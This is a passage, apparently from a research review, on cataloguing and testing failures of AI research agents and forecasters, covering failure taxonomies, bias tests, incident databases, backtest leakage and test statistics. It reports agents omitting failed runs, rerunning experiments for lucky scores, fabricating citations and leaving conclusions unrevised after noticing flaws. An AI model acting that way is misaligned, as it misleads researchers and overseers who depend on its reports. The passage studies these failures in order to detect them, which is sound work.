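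The human reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found serious faults from the papers alone. They saw that the conclusions did not follow from the experiments the agents described, but they had no way to detect an experiment that an agent had left out.

| Flaw | Can a reader find it in the report? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion too broad for the tests described | Yes, with knowledge of the field | The report |
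| Summary broader than its source | Rarely | The source |
| Old method presented as new | Sometimes, if the reader knows the earlier work | Earlier papers and the transcript |
| Best of many runs reported as typical | No, unless the report lists the runs | The record of all runs |
| Data replaced or cut down | Only if the result is implausibly good | The code and data files |
| Training on test data | Only if the result is implausibly good | The code |

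A log is useful only if it is complete. An agent that writes its own research diary can leave failed runs out of that too, so the surrounding program has to record them automatically. Reading the log is also slow. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team behind the two rejected papers spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs.

Automated checkers have improved quickly since Luo and colleagues' experiment. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many errors AI checkers find in policy evaluation papers. The share found by the best models rose from about 30% to about five in six over some eighteen months, ending in February 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, found 99% on a set of papers with one error each. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, so a checker that flagged nearly everything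 could score as high. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms separately, with an earlier model.

Checkers have improved, but the reports are still unreliable. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* covered a study of 135 papers written by nine AI agents. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the papers (84%), and only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. The study also pointed to the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

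### Whether human researchers are a fair baseline

Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier studies in which scientists and science reporters also often generalised beyond their evidence. The Journal Watch summaries are a demanding comparison because specialists wrote them for other specialists. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate, so models might compare better with their summaries. The right comparison is with whatever the user would otherwise read, such as the paper's abstract.

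Epoch's comparison is also demanding because the human method came from a successful paper, while many human attempts to invent a training method fail and are never published. The test therefore shows that the models did not match a good human result, but not whether they exaggerated more than people whose projects had failed would have. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors had also spent far longer than six days on their questions. Lack of money was not the agents' main problem, since both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

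Conference acceptance would be a poor substitute for these comparisons. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Leaving out unsuccessful runs is common in human research as well. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI agents. None of the repositories reported how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped alongside the headline scores. The paper also documents 37 cases in which the choice of reporting rule could change results such as success rates or costs. Omitting a count by convention is less serious than rerunning an experiment to get a lucky score, but a reader can't tell from the published score which happened.

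Misconduct by AI systems is also easier to document than misconduct by people. Epoch could read Fable 5's stated reason for its reruns, whereas a human researcher who did the same would leave no transcript. Studies that rely on such records will tend to find more misconduct in AI systems than in people, even if the rates are equal. A fairer study would give human teams and agents the same questions, budgets and deadlines, record every run, and include the projects that failed. Reviewers would then compare each report with its record without knowing who wrote it. None of these studies did that, so they show that AI research reports overstate their evidence, but not that human reports do so less often.

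## How existing catalogues of failures were built

The failures described so far come from separate studies that define and count failures differently. A catalogue organises such failures in one record, with the evidence for each. Researchers have built catalogues by sorting the faults in AI systems' transcripts, testing models for biases that psychologists found in people, and collecting real cases in which an AI error caused trouble. Each method finds some failures easily and misses others.

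### Sorting the faults in transcripts

DEFT, the Deep Research Failure Taxonomy, is an early catalogue made specifically for research agents. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built it from about 1,000 reports (*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, 2025). They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of starting with a finished list.

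Five language models from different companies read the records of nine research agents, then named and briefly described each kind of fault they found. On the same half of the records, DeepSeek-V3.1 named 477 kinds and Grok 4 named only 29. Researchers merged similar entries and dropped rare ones, which left 51, then grouped these into 14 categories over three rounds. In each round, three experts independently labelled a sample of up to 54 records, then spent about five hours settling disagreements and refining the definitions. When the researchers applied the categories to 36 records from two other agents, they found no new ones.

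The largest category is fabrication, with 19% of failures. Too little searching accounts for 16%, while shallow analysis, departures from the requested style or format, and misunderstood requests account for about 11% each. These are shares of all recorded failures, not of reports, so a category's share can grow as a model improves even if that failure has not become more common. If a new version halves every other kind of failure but fabricates as often as before, fabrication's share rises from 19% to 32%.

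*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers systems in which several AI agents work together, as they do in many research assistants. Six human experts studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks. The resulting taxonomy has 14 categories in three groups: faults in the system's design (such as repeating steps), misalignment between agents (such as ignoring another agent's input) and faults in checking the result. The paper doesn't present the list as complete.

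DEFT is not independent confirmation of MAST, because it gave the five models three starting categories based on earlier work, including MAST. One of those categories, "Failure to Understand Requirements", is in the final list with one word of its definition changed.

The most detailed catalogue of research agents' failures so far is the AutoResearch Failure Taxonomy (ARFT). In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 100 research tasks each and classified the failures by research stage and suspected cause. In the most common of the 45 patterns, found in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unrevised.

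| | DEFT | MAST | ARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | About 1,000 reports | Over 200 tasks | 800 research runs |
| First coders | Five language models | Human experts | Human experts |
| Categories | 14 | 14 | 45 |
| Agreement between people | Not comparable | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Agreement between people and AI | 0.82 and 0.85, on three broad groups | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The figures for DEFT are Krippendorff's alpha and the others are Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale.

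ARFT's AI grader could open each run's code, logs and data. A model that read only the transcript agreed with the experts much less than ARFT's grader did, with a kappa of 0.53. Access to the files probably explains much of the difference, although ARFT's grader also followed more detailed instructions.

ARFT's explanations of failures are less well supported than its descriptions of them. Fei and colleagues attribute the main failures to the models, not the scaffolds, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But no model ran in more than one scaffold, and six of the eight ran in Claude Code, so the design can't separate the effects of the model from those of the scaffold.

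### What agreement between coders is worth

Coders can agree on a category and still be wrong about the facts. DEFT's published example of a failure report, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes "Obsidian Bases", a feature of the note-taking program Obsidian, as an agent's invention. It also describes the archiving of an Obsidian plugin on July 28, 2025 as a false future event. Both are real. Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) lists the announcement of Bases in May of that year, and the plugin's page, RafaelGB's *Database folder plugin*, shows that its owner archived it on July 28.

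Gemini probably had an earlier training cutoff and mistook newer facts for fabrications. One example can't show how often this happened, and the failure reports only supplemented the original records. But fabrication is DEFT's largest category, so even a modest number of such mistakes would matter. A model that grades facts needs access to search so that it can check claims newer than its training data.

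High agreement may also depend on who the coders are. ARFT's kappa of 0.85 comes from the fifth round of labelling, after the experts had repeatedly revised the definitions together. People who have settled their disagreements this way are likely to agree more than newcomers.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested whether people new to a failure category would apply it the same way a model did. Twelve models solved mathematical word problems in eleven languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked their solutions for "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary detail but later drops or misuses it. Native speakers judged 179 of the same solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with Claude on whether the answer was right (kappa 0.932) but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer showed compositional collapse (kappa 0.093).

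Two native speakers agreed fairly well on clear cases (0.659), so the category itself was usable. The main problem was Claude's prompt. When Beesetty gave Claude the native speakers' instructions, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. A catalogue should therefore include the grader's exact instructions along with the name of the failure. Shared instructions may not be enough for finer distinctions, though. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even with identical inputs and definitions.

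Errors in the test caused some of the apparent failures. The Bengali and Chinese translations of one problem lacked a necessary clause, so the reference answer no longer matched the question. Across all rounds, Claude reported compositional collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did. Without the round that contained the faulty problem, the ratio was only 1.17.

### Borrowing biases from psychology

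Researchers can build a catalogue without transcripts by starting from the errors psychologists have already found in people. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues began with a chart of 188 human biases. They counted how many management publications mentioned each one and chose the 30 most discussed, replacing a few that they couldn't test or that duplicated others.

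Each test for a bias has two versions of a decision that differ only in the part meant to cause the bias. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. Before that decision, the second version adds a question about whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. GPT-4o adapted the tests to 200 management scenarios, and five variations of each test in each scenario brought the total to 30,000.

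All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models tested, which are now old, but a small effect in a few models is enough to meet that standard. The choice of biases also reflects what people write about management, so it is weak evidence of which errors are most common or harmful in models.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight human biases and collected 2.8 million responses. The models gave the answer the bias would predict in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often random guessing would give the same answer. If one of four options fits the bias, for example, guessing would pick it 25% of the time.

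Categories of human bias only partly fit models. The term "anchoring" is useful for both people and models, and the test with two versions works on both, but the strength of anchoring in people is a poor guide to its strength in models. In the random-number test described earlier, Qwen3-8B anchored far more than people typically do, while GPT-OSS-120B barely anchored at all. The causes may differ too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used Malberg's tests and, as its title indicates, traced models' biases to pretraining, with later training modifying them.

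A list of human biases also omits errors that models make but human analysts are unlikely to. A model may name the right clinical trial but give the identifier of an eye study, or report 90% confidence in No as a 90% chance of Yes. Its training data also ends at a certain date, so it can miss later events.

*PetriBench* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to diagnose failed answers without a list of categories, to avoid imposing human expectations. Another run of the model grouped the diagnoses, and a person merged the groups into five categories. This method could reveal errors that psychologists have never named, but the model may overlook errors that it tends to make itself.

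### Court cases and news reports

Incident databases record errors that people failed to catch in time. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin maintains one, *AI Hallucination Cases*, for court cases involving AI-invented material, usually fake citations. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Charlotin normally leaves out cases where this was only alleged, but makes some exceptions.

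The list has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in about May 2025, and Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, found 2,184 on the list in October 2026. Lawyers may be making the mistake more often because more of them use AI, and judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting it. The list doesn't show how much each contributed to the growth, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers wrote with AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed.

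The United States accounts for 1,492 of the cases, or 68%. Countries differ in how much lawyers use AI and how easy it is to find court decisions, so this share doesn't show that American lawyers are the most careless. To estimate an error rate, researchers have to test the tools directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that did so and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools with access to documents.

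The AI Incident Database covers many more kinds of harm, from accidents with self-driving cars to discrimination by algorithms. Its founders took inspiration from CVE, a public list of known software vulnerabilities. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) describes how editors apply written guidelines developed over years. At the time, the database contained more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports. Editors often can't establish an incident's cause, its severity or the technical details of the system involved, and a tester can't reproduce a failure without the model version and the prompt.

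News coverage determines much of what reaches the AI Incident Database. According to the database, political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes can influence which incidents journalists report. The OECD found that media attention shifts between themes such as child safety, cyberattacks and health, so a rise in reports may reflect more interest in a problem rather than more cases of it. A slightly overconfident forecast that an assistant gives a company will almost never make the news.

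These databases are still useful for finding examples and comparing consequences. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects the AI Incident Database's statistics, but compares similar incidents to study why only some led to a response, which laboratory transcripts can't show.

### The missing catalogue for forecasters

No catalogue specifically for AI forecasters appears to exist. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* comes closest, comparing three failures on prediction-market questions with the categories in MAST. In the first, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In the second, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, agents seeking consensus settled on a middle value, a failure that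 didn't fit any MAST category cleanly.

*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) analyses failures in a related task, forecasting a series of numbers using written context. Its AI judges agreed well with people (kappas of 0.81 to 0.84), but they were judging the models' explanations, so this agreement is little evidence about whether AI judges could recognise a badly calibrated probability.

Sorting transcripts works less well for forecasts than for reports, because a coder can find an invented source in a single report but can detect overconfidence only across many forecasts. A catalogue of forecasting failures would therefore need reliability tables and consistency scores as well as transcripts.

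### What a useful entry contains

DEFT and ARFT mostly define each error without giving the conditions under which it recurs. Malberg's tests are more specific, because each contains the wording meant to cause the bias. A useful entry would be equally specific and would include real examples and a record of which models researchers have tested.

The table gives such an entry for invented references, using results from the earlier section on citations and from Fei and colleagues.

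| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The user asks for a sourced answer on a specialised subject, and the model can search but may rely on memory |
| Example | GLM-5.1 cites a clinical trial registration number from memory, and no such trial exists |
| Measure | Share of cited works that neither a database lookup nor a manual search can find |
| Models and dates | GLM-5.1 in Jeong's audit (2026); GLM-5.2, GPT-5 mini and six others in Fei and colleagues (August 2026) |
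| Rate | GLM-5.1: about 15% of citations; GLM-5.2: 13 of 100 runs; GPT-5 mini: 61 of 100 runs |
| Suspected cause | The model composes references from memory; scoring that rewards guessing may contribute, but this is untested |
| Known fix | A tool for checking links cut GPT-5.1's dead links from 16.0% to 0.6%; it worked less well with GPT-5 nano |
| Status | Active; no comparable rate for the strongest models of late 2026 |

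The two GLM rates look similar but are not comparable, because one counts citations and the other counts runs with at least one invented source. Fei and colleagues also call their category "hallucinated evidence", so it may be somewhat broader than invented references. An entry needs to state such differences next to the numbers so that readers don't compare them directly.

A catalogue should record the cause of a failure in a separate field, not in the failure's name. DEFT calls its largest category "Strategic Content Fabrication", which implies that the agent intended to deceive. A transcript can show that a figure has no source, but it rarely shows why the agent wrote it. A name like "invented reference" will still be accurate when researchers find a better explanation for the failure.

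A catalogue entry should give the model and date for a fix, just as it should for a failure rate. An entry that listed the √3 correction as a known fix for hedging, without saying that the evidence came from the AIA Forecaster in 2025, would have misled readers about GPT-5.1.

### One failure in several categories

An invented reference can fit several categories. DEFT's example of a verification failure is a report that cites articles whose entries in PubMed Central, a medical archive, do not exist. This example would also fit DEFT's definition of fabrication, so the number of fabrications depends partly on which category the coder chooses.

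Beesetty measured how much the order of the categories affects the results. Claude recorded the evidence for each category separately, and a program then checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned each failure to the first one that matched. Of the failures, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category. Swapping the order of two categories changed which category was most common for 11 of the 12 models. Across all possible orders, the share of failures labelled "compositional collapse" ranged from 26% to 76%.

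*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reduces the problem by giving each failed run one main MAST category and listing any others as secondary. Choosing the main category still requires a judgment about which failure mattered most. Counting each failure separately and listing a run under every category it fits is simpler. Fei and colleagues did this and recorded 12,712 failures in 800 runs, or about 16 per run. The percentages of runs in each category then add up to far more than 100%, but adding a new category doesn't change the percentages for existing ones.

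Overlap between catalogues is hard to resolve. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compared its categories with those in MAST and found only an approximate match. Sometimes several categories corresponded to one in MAST, and some had no counterpart. Anyone merging two catalogues should therefore relabel the original examples under one set of definitions instead of combining the published rates.

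### Retiring entries and keeping the list current

An entry should become dormant when current models no longer show the failure, but it should stay on the list because a later model may show it again. A short test is not enough to make an entry dormant. If a failure doesn't occur in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). That rate may be acceptable for a formatting error but not for a wrong voting deadline.

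Rare failures can also belong in a catalogue from the start. Fei and colleagues kept two patterns that they found only once and three times, respectively, in 800 runs, whereas the DEFT team discarded rare concepts early on. Discarding them makes a catalogue easier to use, but a tester needs to know about a rare error if it has serious consequences.

A catalogue's maintainer should withdraw entries for failures that were never real. KalshiBench's finding that GPT-5.2 was by far the most overconfident model is a candidate for withdrawal because it was probably mostly an artefact. The maintainer should keep the withdrawn entry visible and give the reason, so that nobody adds it again from the original paper.

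Research teams have little incentive to update an old taxonomy, because a new one is easier to publish. DEFT still describes systems such as OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Charlotin's list had been updated two days before Vaquill checked it, but it relies heavily on one person. According to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), Charlotin also offers a reference checker with paid plans. That gives Charlotin a commercial interest in the problem, although anyone can download the data and compare it with the court decisions.

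The AI Incident Database relies less on any one person because it has several editors and written rules. A catalogue of forecasting and research failures could work similarly, with users and AI companies submitting examples and independent editors reproducing them. The companies have the most transcripts, but they have a reason to declare their own failures fixed. An editor should therefore rerun an entry's example before changing its status, and publish the model version, prompt and date of the rerun.

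## Turning a recorded failure into a test for every new model

Turning a catalogue entry into a test requires prompts that trigger the failure, a rule for recognising it in the answers, and a limit on how often it may occur. The test can then run on every new model, which is useful because a failure can appear in one model and disappear in the next. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) measured whether Anthropic's models preserve the small tests that programmers embed in Python code. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them.

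A better average can hide such a change. If an old model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 85, the successor may have gained 15 correct answers and lost 10. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls the lost answers "negative flips". As its title indicates, no general signal predicts which answers a new version will lose, so a tester has to rerun each question.

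### CheckList and its types of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this practice from software engineering with CheckList, a method and free tool for testing language programs. It uses three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test asks simple questions with known right answers.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same.
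- A directional test changes something that should matter and checks that the answer moves the right way.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied all three to a commercial program that classified texts as positive or negative. It failed on 76.4% of simple sentences with a negation, such as "I didn't love the food". Replacing one place name with another changed its classification of 20.8% of texts, and adding an insult made it rate 34.6% of texts as more positive. Programs for this task had seemed as accurate as people on standard benchmarks.

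These programs are long obsolete, but the types of test still fit most of the failures described so far. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Failure | Test | Type | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Ask for sources and look each one up | Minimum functionality | Hours |
| Outdated fact | Ask about rules that changed recently | Minimum functionality | Hours |
| Unsupported citation | Read the cited source | Minimum functionality | Days |
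| Summary broader than its source | Count how many of the source's limits the summary keeps | Minimum functionality | Days |
| Sensitivity to wording or irrelevant numbers | Reword the question, or add a phone's battery level | Invariance | Hours |
| Sycophancy | Attribute the same opinion to the user or to a stranger | Invariance | Hours |
| Too much weight on the last article | Reverse the order of the articles | Invariance | Hours |
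| Selective reporting of experiments | Reverse the test scores and see whether the system picks a different experiment | Invariance | Days |
| Contradictory forecasts | Ask about an event and its negation | Directional | Hours |
| Resistance to valid correction | Add decisive evidence | Directional | Hours |
| Overconfidence or hedging | Compare many forecasts with outcomes | None of the three | Weeks or months |

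Overconfidence doesn't fit because no single forecast of 90% is wrong.

Each invariance test needs a directional one beside it, as the user-and-stranger test did, to catch models that never change their answers.

### What can run on the day of release

Invariance and directional tests don't need right answers, so a tester can run them on questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. They work best on these questions, because a model that already knows the answer is harder to anchor. For each new model, a tester should therefore keep the form of the prompts fixed but replace the events with ones that haven't been resolved yet.

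Calibration can't be measured until outcomes are known, but a tester can compare the model's forecasts on open questions with market prices before then. If the log odds of the model's forecasts are typically half those of the market, so that it gives 75% where the market price is 90%, this suggests that the model hedges. It is only an early warning, because the market could be wrong instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model with search can match the human crowd by copying its forecast, so the tester also has to keep market prices out of the model's search results.

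### Why old questions mislead

In a backtest, the tester asks a model about events that have already happened, as if from an earlier date, and can score the forecasts at once. The danger is leakage, which means the model has access to the answers. The risk grows with each new model because its training data usually extend later than its predecessor's, and may include answers to questions that were safe for the old model.

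The remaining safe period can be very short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1 and gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so a tester on release day had about two months of events to ask about. Stated cutoffs are also approximate. *Pitfalls* describes a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When the prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date for a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The answer may have been a guess, since news reports in October had already discussed a November visit. *Pitfalls* recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, which would have left no questions for Fable 5.1 on release day.

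Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. The models did much better on events before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned anything from after 2023, so reading it would not have exposed the leak.

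The later questions may have been harder, which could explain some of the remaining gap. But Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a better Brier score than GPT-5.1, whose data did not (0.136 versus 0.204). On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

Leaks can also come through search. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected pages for 393 resolved questions, using Google's filter for pages from before a given date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One page was a 2016 article about North Korean missiles with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023.

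El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 events for which the search had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks. The experiment used the worst-affected questions, so the average effect on a backtest would be smaller. But a low rate of leaks per page can still affect many questions. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of pages leaked in their own system. At that rate, a forecaster that reads 40 pages per question would see at least one leak on about half of the questions, assuming the leaks are spread at random.

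Choosing only resolved questions can also give away the answer. *Pitfalls* gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question had resolved by 2025 can deduce that the answer is No. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had this kind of flaw. The remedy is to keep only questions that would have resolved by the time of the test whether the answer was Yes or No.

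### How to tell whether a backtest has leaked

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, and treats a better score on the older questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that this check fails. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model knows more about the world around its cutoff than about the world a year later, and this legitimate advantage looks the same as leakage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage.

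Their model of leakage explains why a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Suppose an event happened, and a model without any leaked information would have forecast 40%, for a Brier score of 0.36. A vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, and the score falls to 0.09. In general, if the memory moves the forecast by a share w of the distance to the outcome, the error falls by

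$$w(2-w)$$

of its original value. With w at one half, the model gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of one model on documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents included the outcomes. Training on one document with the outcome per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and training on 64 per question improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the improvement fairly well, except on the hardest questions, where it overestimated it.

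A better check is to look for a sudden jump in accuracy at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. With this method, Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 when they compared it with archived forecasts by earlier OpenAI models. A separate comparison of four leading models, including GPT-5.5, found no significant jump, but it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11 or larger. Some of these tests could have missed the whole effect of 64 documents per question.

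Researchers can stop search leaks by saving the sources in advance. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and lets the model read only Reddit posts from before a chosen date. The archive never changes, so later edits can't leak in. The model may still have learned the answer in training unless the chosen date is later than its training cutoff, so questions for testing calibration expire as new models are trained on more recent data. To compare a new model with an old one, a tester has to run both on questions that are new to both, which is only possible while the old model is still available.

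### A small suite in numbers

Suppose a tester checks a new model with 300 citations, 100 pairs of prompts and 200 forecasts of 90%.

The model invents none of the 300 citations. If its true fabrication rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the rate is probably below 1%. For any sample of n independent citations with no fabrications, the corresponding upper limit is about 3/n. The model may still invent references occasionally, since one that fabricates two in every thousand, slightly more than the rate in the cardiology reviews, would produce no fabrications in a sample of 300 about 55% of the time. Higher rates can be detected with far fewer citations. If 15% of a model's citations are fabricated, as with GLM-5.1 in Jeong's audit, a sample of 30 will include at least one fabrication more than 99% of the time.

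The 100 pairs test whether an irrelevant change of framing moves the forecast. The tester subtracts one forecast from the other in each pair and averages the differences. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the average is then 12/√100, or 1.2 points, and

$$\text{smallest detectable shift} \approx 2.8 \times 1.2 \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power). Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many pairs. Fewer than ten pairs are enough to detect a 15-point excess like the one in the sycophancy example.

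Adding questions usually helps more than repeating runs. When Lu and Zhang reran Qwen2.5-7B, its forecasts differed by an average of six points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5. If the new model varies as much, repetition can reduce the part of the 12 points that comes from variation between runs, but not the part that comes from real differences between questions. Running each of the 100 pairs five times would lower the detectable shift from 3.4 to 2.8 points. Running 500 different pairs once each, which takes the same number of runs, would lower it to 1.5.

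Showing that a new model is worse than the old one takes more data than showing that it has a fault. With 100 pairs for each model, the standard error of the difference between the models is about 1.7 points, so the tester could reliably detect only a change of about 4.8 points or more. Giving both models the same questions helps if the questions that shift one model's answers also tend to shift the other's.

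For the 200 forecasts of 90%, the standard error of the share that come true is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

If the model is well calibrated, between about 86% and 94% of the events it forecasts at 90% should happen. The test would usually catch a model whose 90% forecasts come true 83% of the time, but it would often miss one whose forecasts come true 87% of the time. Reliably detecting an error of two percentage points would take roughly 1,800 forecasts.

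In KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 gave probabilities of at least 90% or below 10% on 56 of 300 questions. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,070 resolved questions to collect even 200 confident forecasts, counting a forecast of 10% as a forecast of 90% that the event won't happen.

### Answers that are not independent

These calculations assume that each answer is separate evidence. Ten citations in one report are not, because a model that skips its search may invent several at once. If m answers come from each report and the correlation between them is ρ, the sample is worth

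$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With ten citations in each of 30 reports and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 citations are worth about 107. A clean result then puts the limit near 3% instead of 1%.

Paraphrases raise the same problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions to test whether models seek resources or influence for themselves, each worded six ways, and treated them as 30 units instead of 180 when estimating uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, cites research in which standard errors that accounted for such groups were more than three times the usual ones. If that applied to the 200 forecasts, their standard error would be more than 6 points, and the test might detect only gross overconfidence.

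Forecasts are particularly prone to this because one event can settle many questions. *Pitfalls* gives the example of a forecaster in 2024 who assumes that one party will win the US presidential election. If the guess is right, the forecaster does well on dozens of questions about policy in 2025. When many models are compared in a backtest, the best one may have won by such a lucky guess. Testing over several separate periods, each with a different starting date, makes luck less likely to decide the result.

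### Thresholds and false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a model without the fault. With twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

A team that delayed a release after every alarm would delay nearly half of its sound models. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by twelve, to about 0.4% for each test. This brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but raises the smallest detectable shift in the 100 pairs from 3.4 to 4.4 points.

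Another option is to repeat any failed test on fresh questions. The chance that at least one of the twelve tests raises two false alarms in a row is only about 3%. But requiring two failures also misses more real faults. If each round detects a shift 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time, so the second round should use more questions.

A tester can measure false alarms by running the whole suite twice on the same model. Kaplan did this with 40 versions of two small models. On the questions about self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

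Before seeing the results, the tester should also decide how large a shift is acceptable, given its consequences, because a statistically significant shift may be too small to matter. Suppose the limit is 5 points and the 100 pairs give an average shift of 3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 5.4. The shift is probably real, but it could be above or below the limit, so the model has neither passed nor failed. If 300 more pairs gave the same average, the interval would narrow to between 1.8 and 4.2, and the model would pass.

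*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that applies preset limits to successive versions of a text classifier. In 81 comparisons it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Separating regressions that block a release from less serious ones is sensible for forecasters and research assistants too. One invented court case might block the release of a legal assistant, while a slight increase in how much a model's answers change when questions are reworded might only require a warning to users.

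A limit on the average score is a poor test because some faults barely change that score. *Pitfalls* describes a hypothetical test in which half of the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight about the rare events would improve the average Brier score by only about 0.024. Rare events need their own test and limit because a new model could lose most of its skill at judging rare disasters without obviously changing its average score.

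### When the grader is wrong

Shin and colleagues' automated checker would wrongly flag about four of 300 sound references. If a single flagged citation were enough to fail a model, almost every sound model would fail, so someone has to look up the flagged references before failing a model. The checker also misses about 3% of faulty references, but this barely changes the 1% limit.

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. *Pitfalls* cites an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI system with search determined how questions resolved. If 2% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster whose 99% forecasts come true 99% of the time will appear to be right only 97% of the time. A tester who mistook this for overconfidence and adjusted the forecasts to correct it would make them less accurate.

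A grader's mistakes matter less when the same grader scores both the old model and the new one, because constant errors largely cancel out. If the tester replaces the grader, the resulting change in scores can look like a change in the model, so the tester should save the old model's answers and have the new grader score them again. The errors also don't cancel if the grader favours the new model's writing style over the old one's.

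Money may be better spent on more questions than on a better grader. In Kaplan's tests, the grader gave the same label to 98.5% of answers when it scored them twice, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the random variation. Most of the rest came from the models, so adding questions would have improved the measurement more than improving the grader. This applies to random errors, not to consistent ones such as mistaking Obsidian Bases for something made up.

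### Testing the whole system

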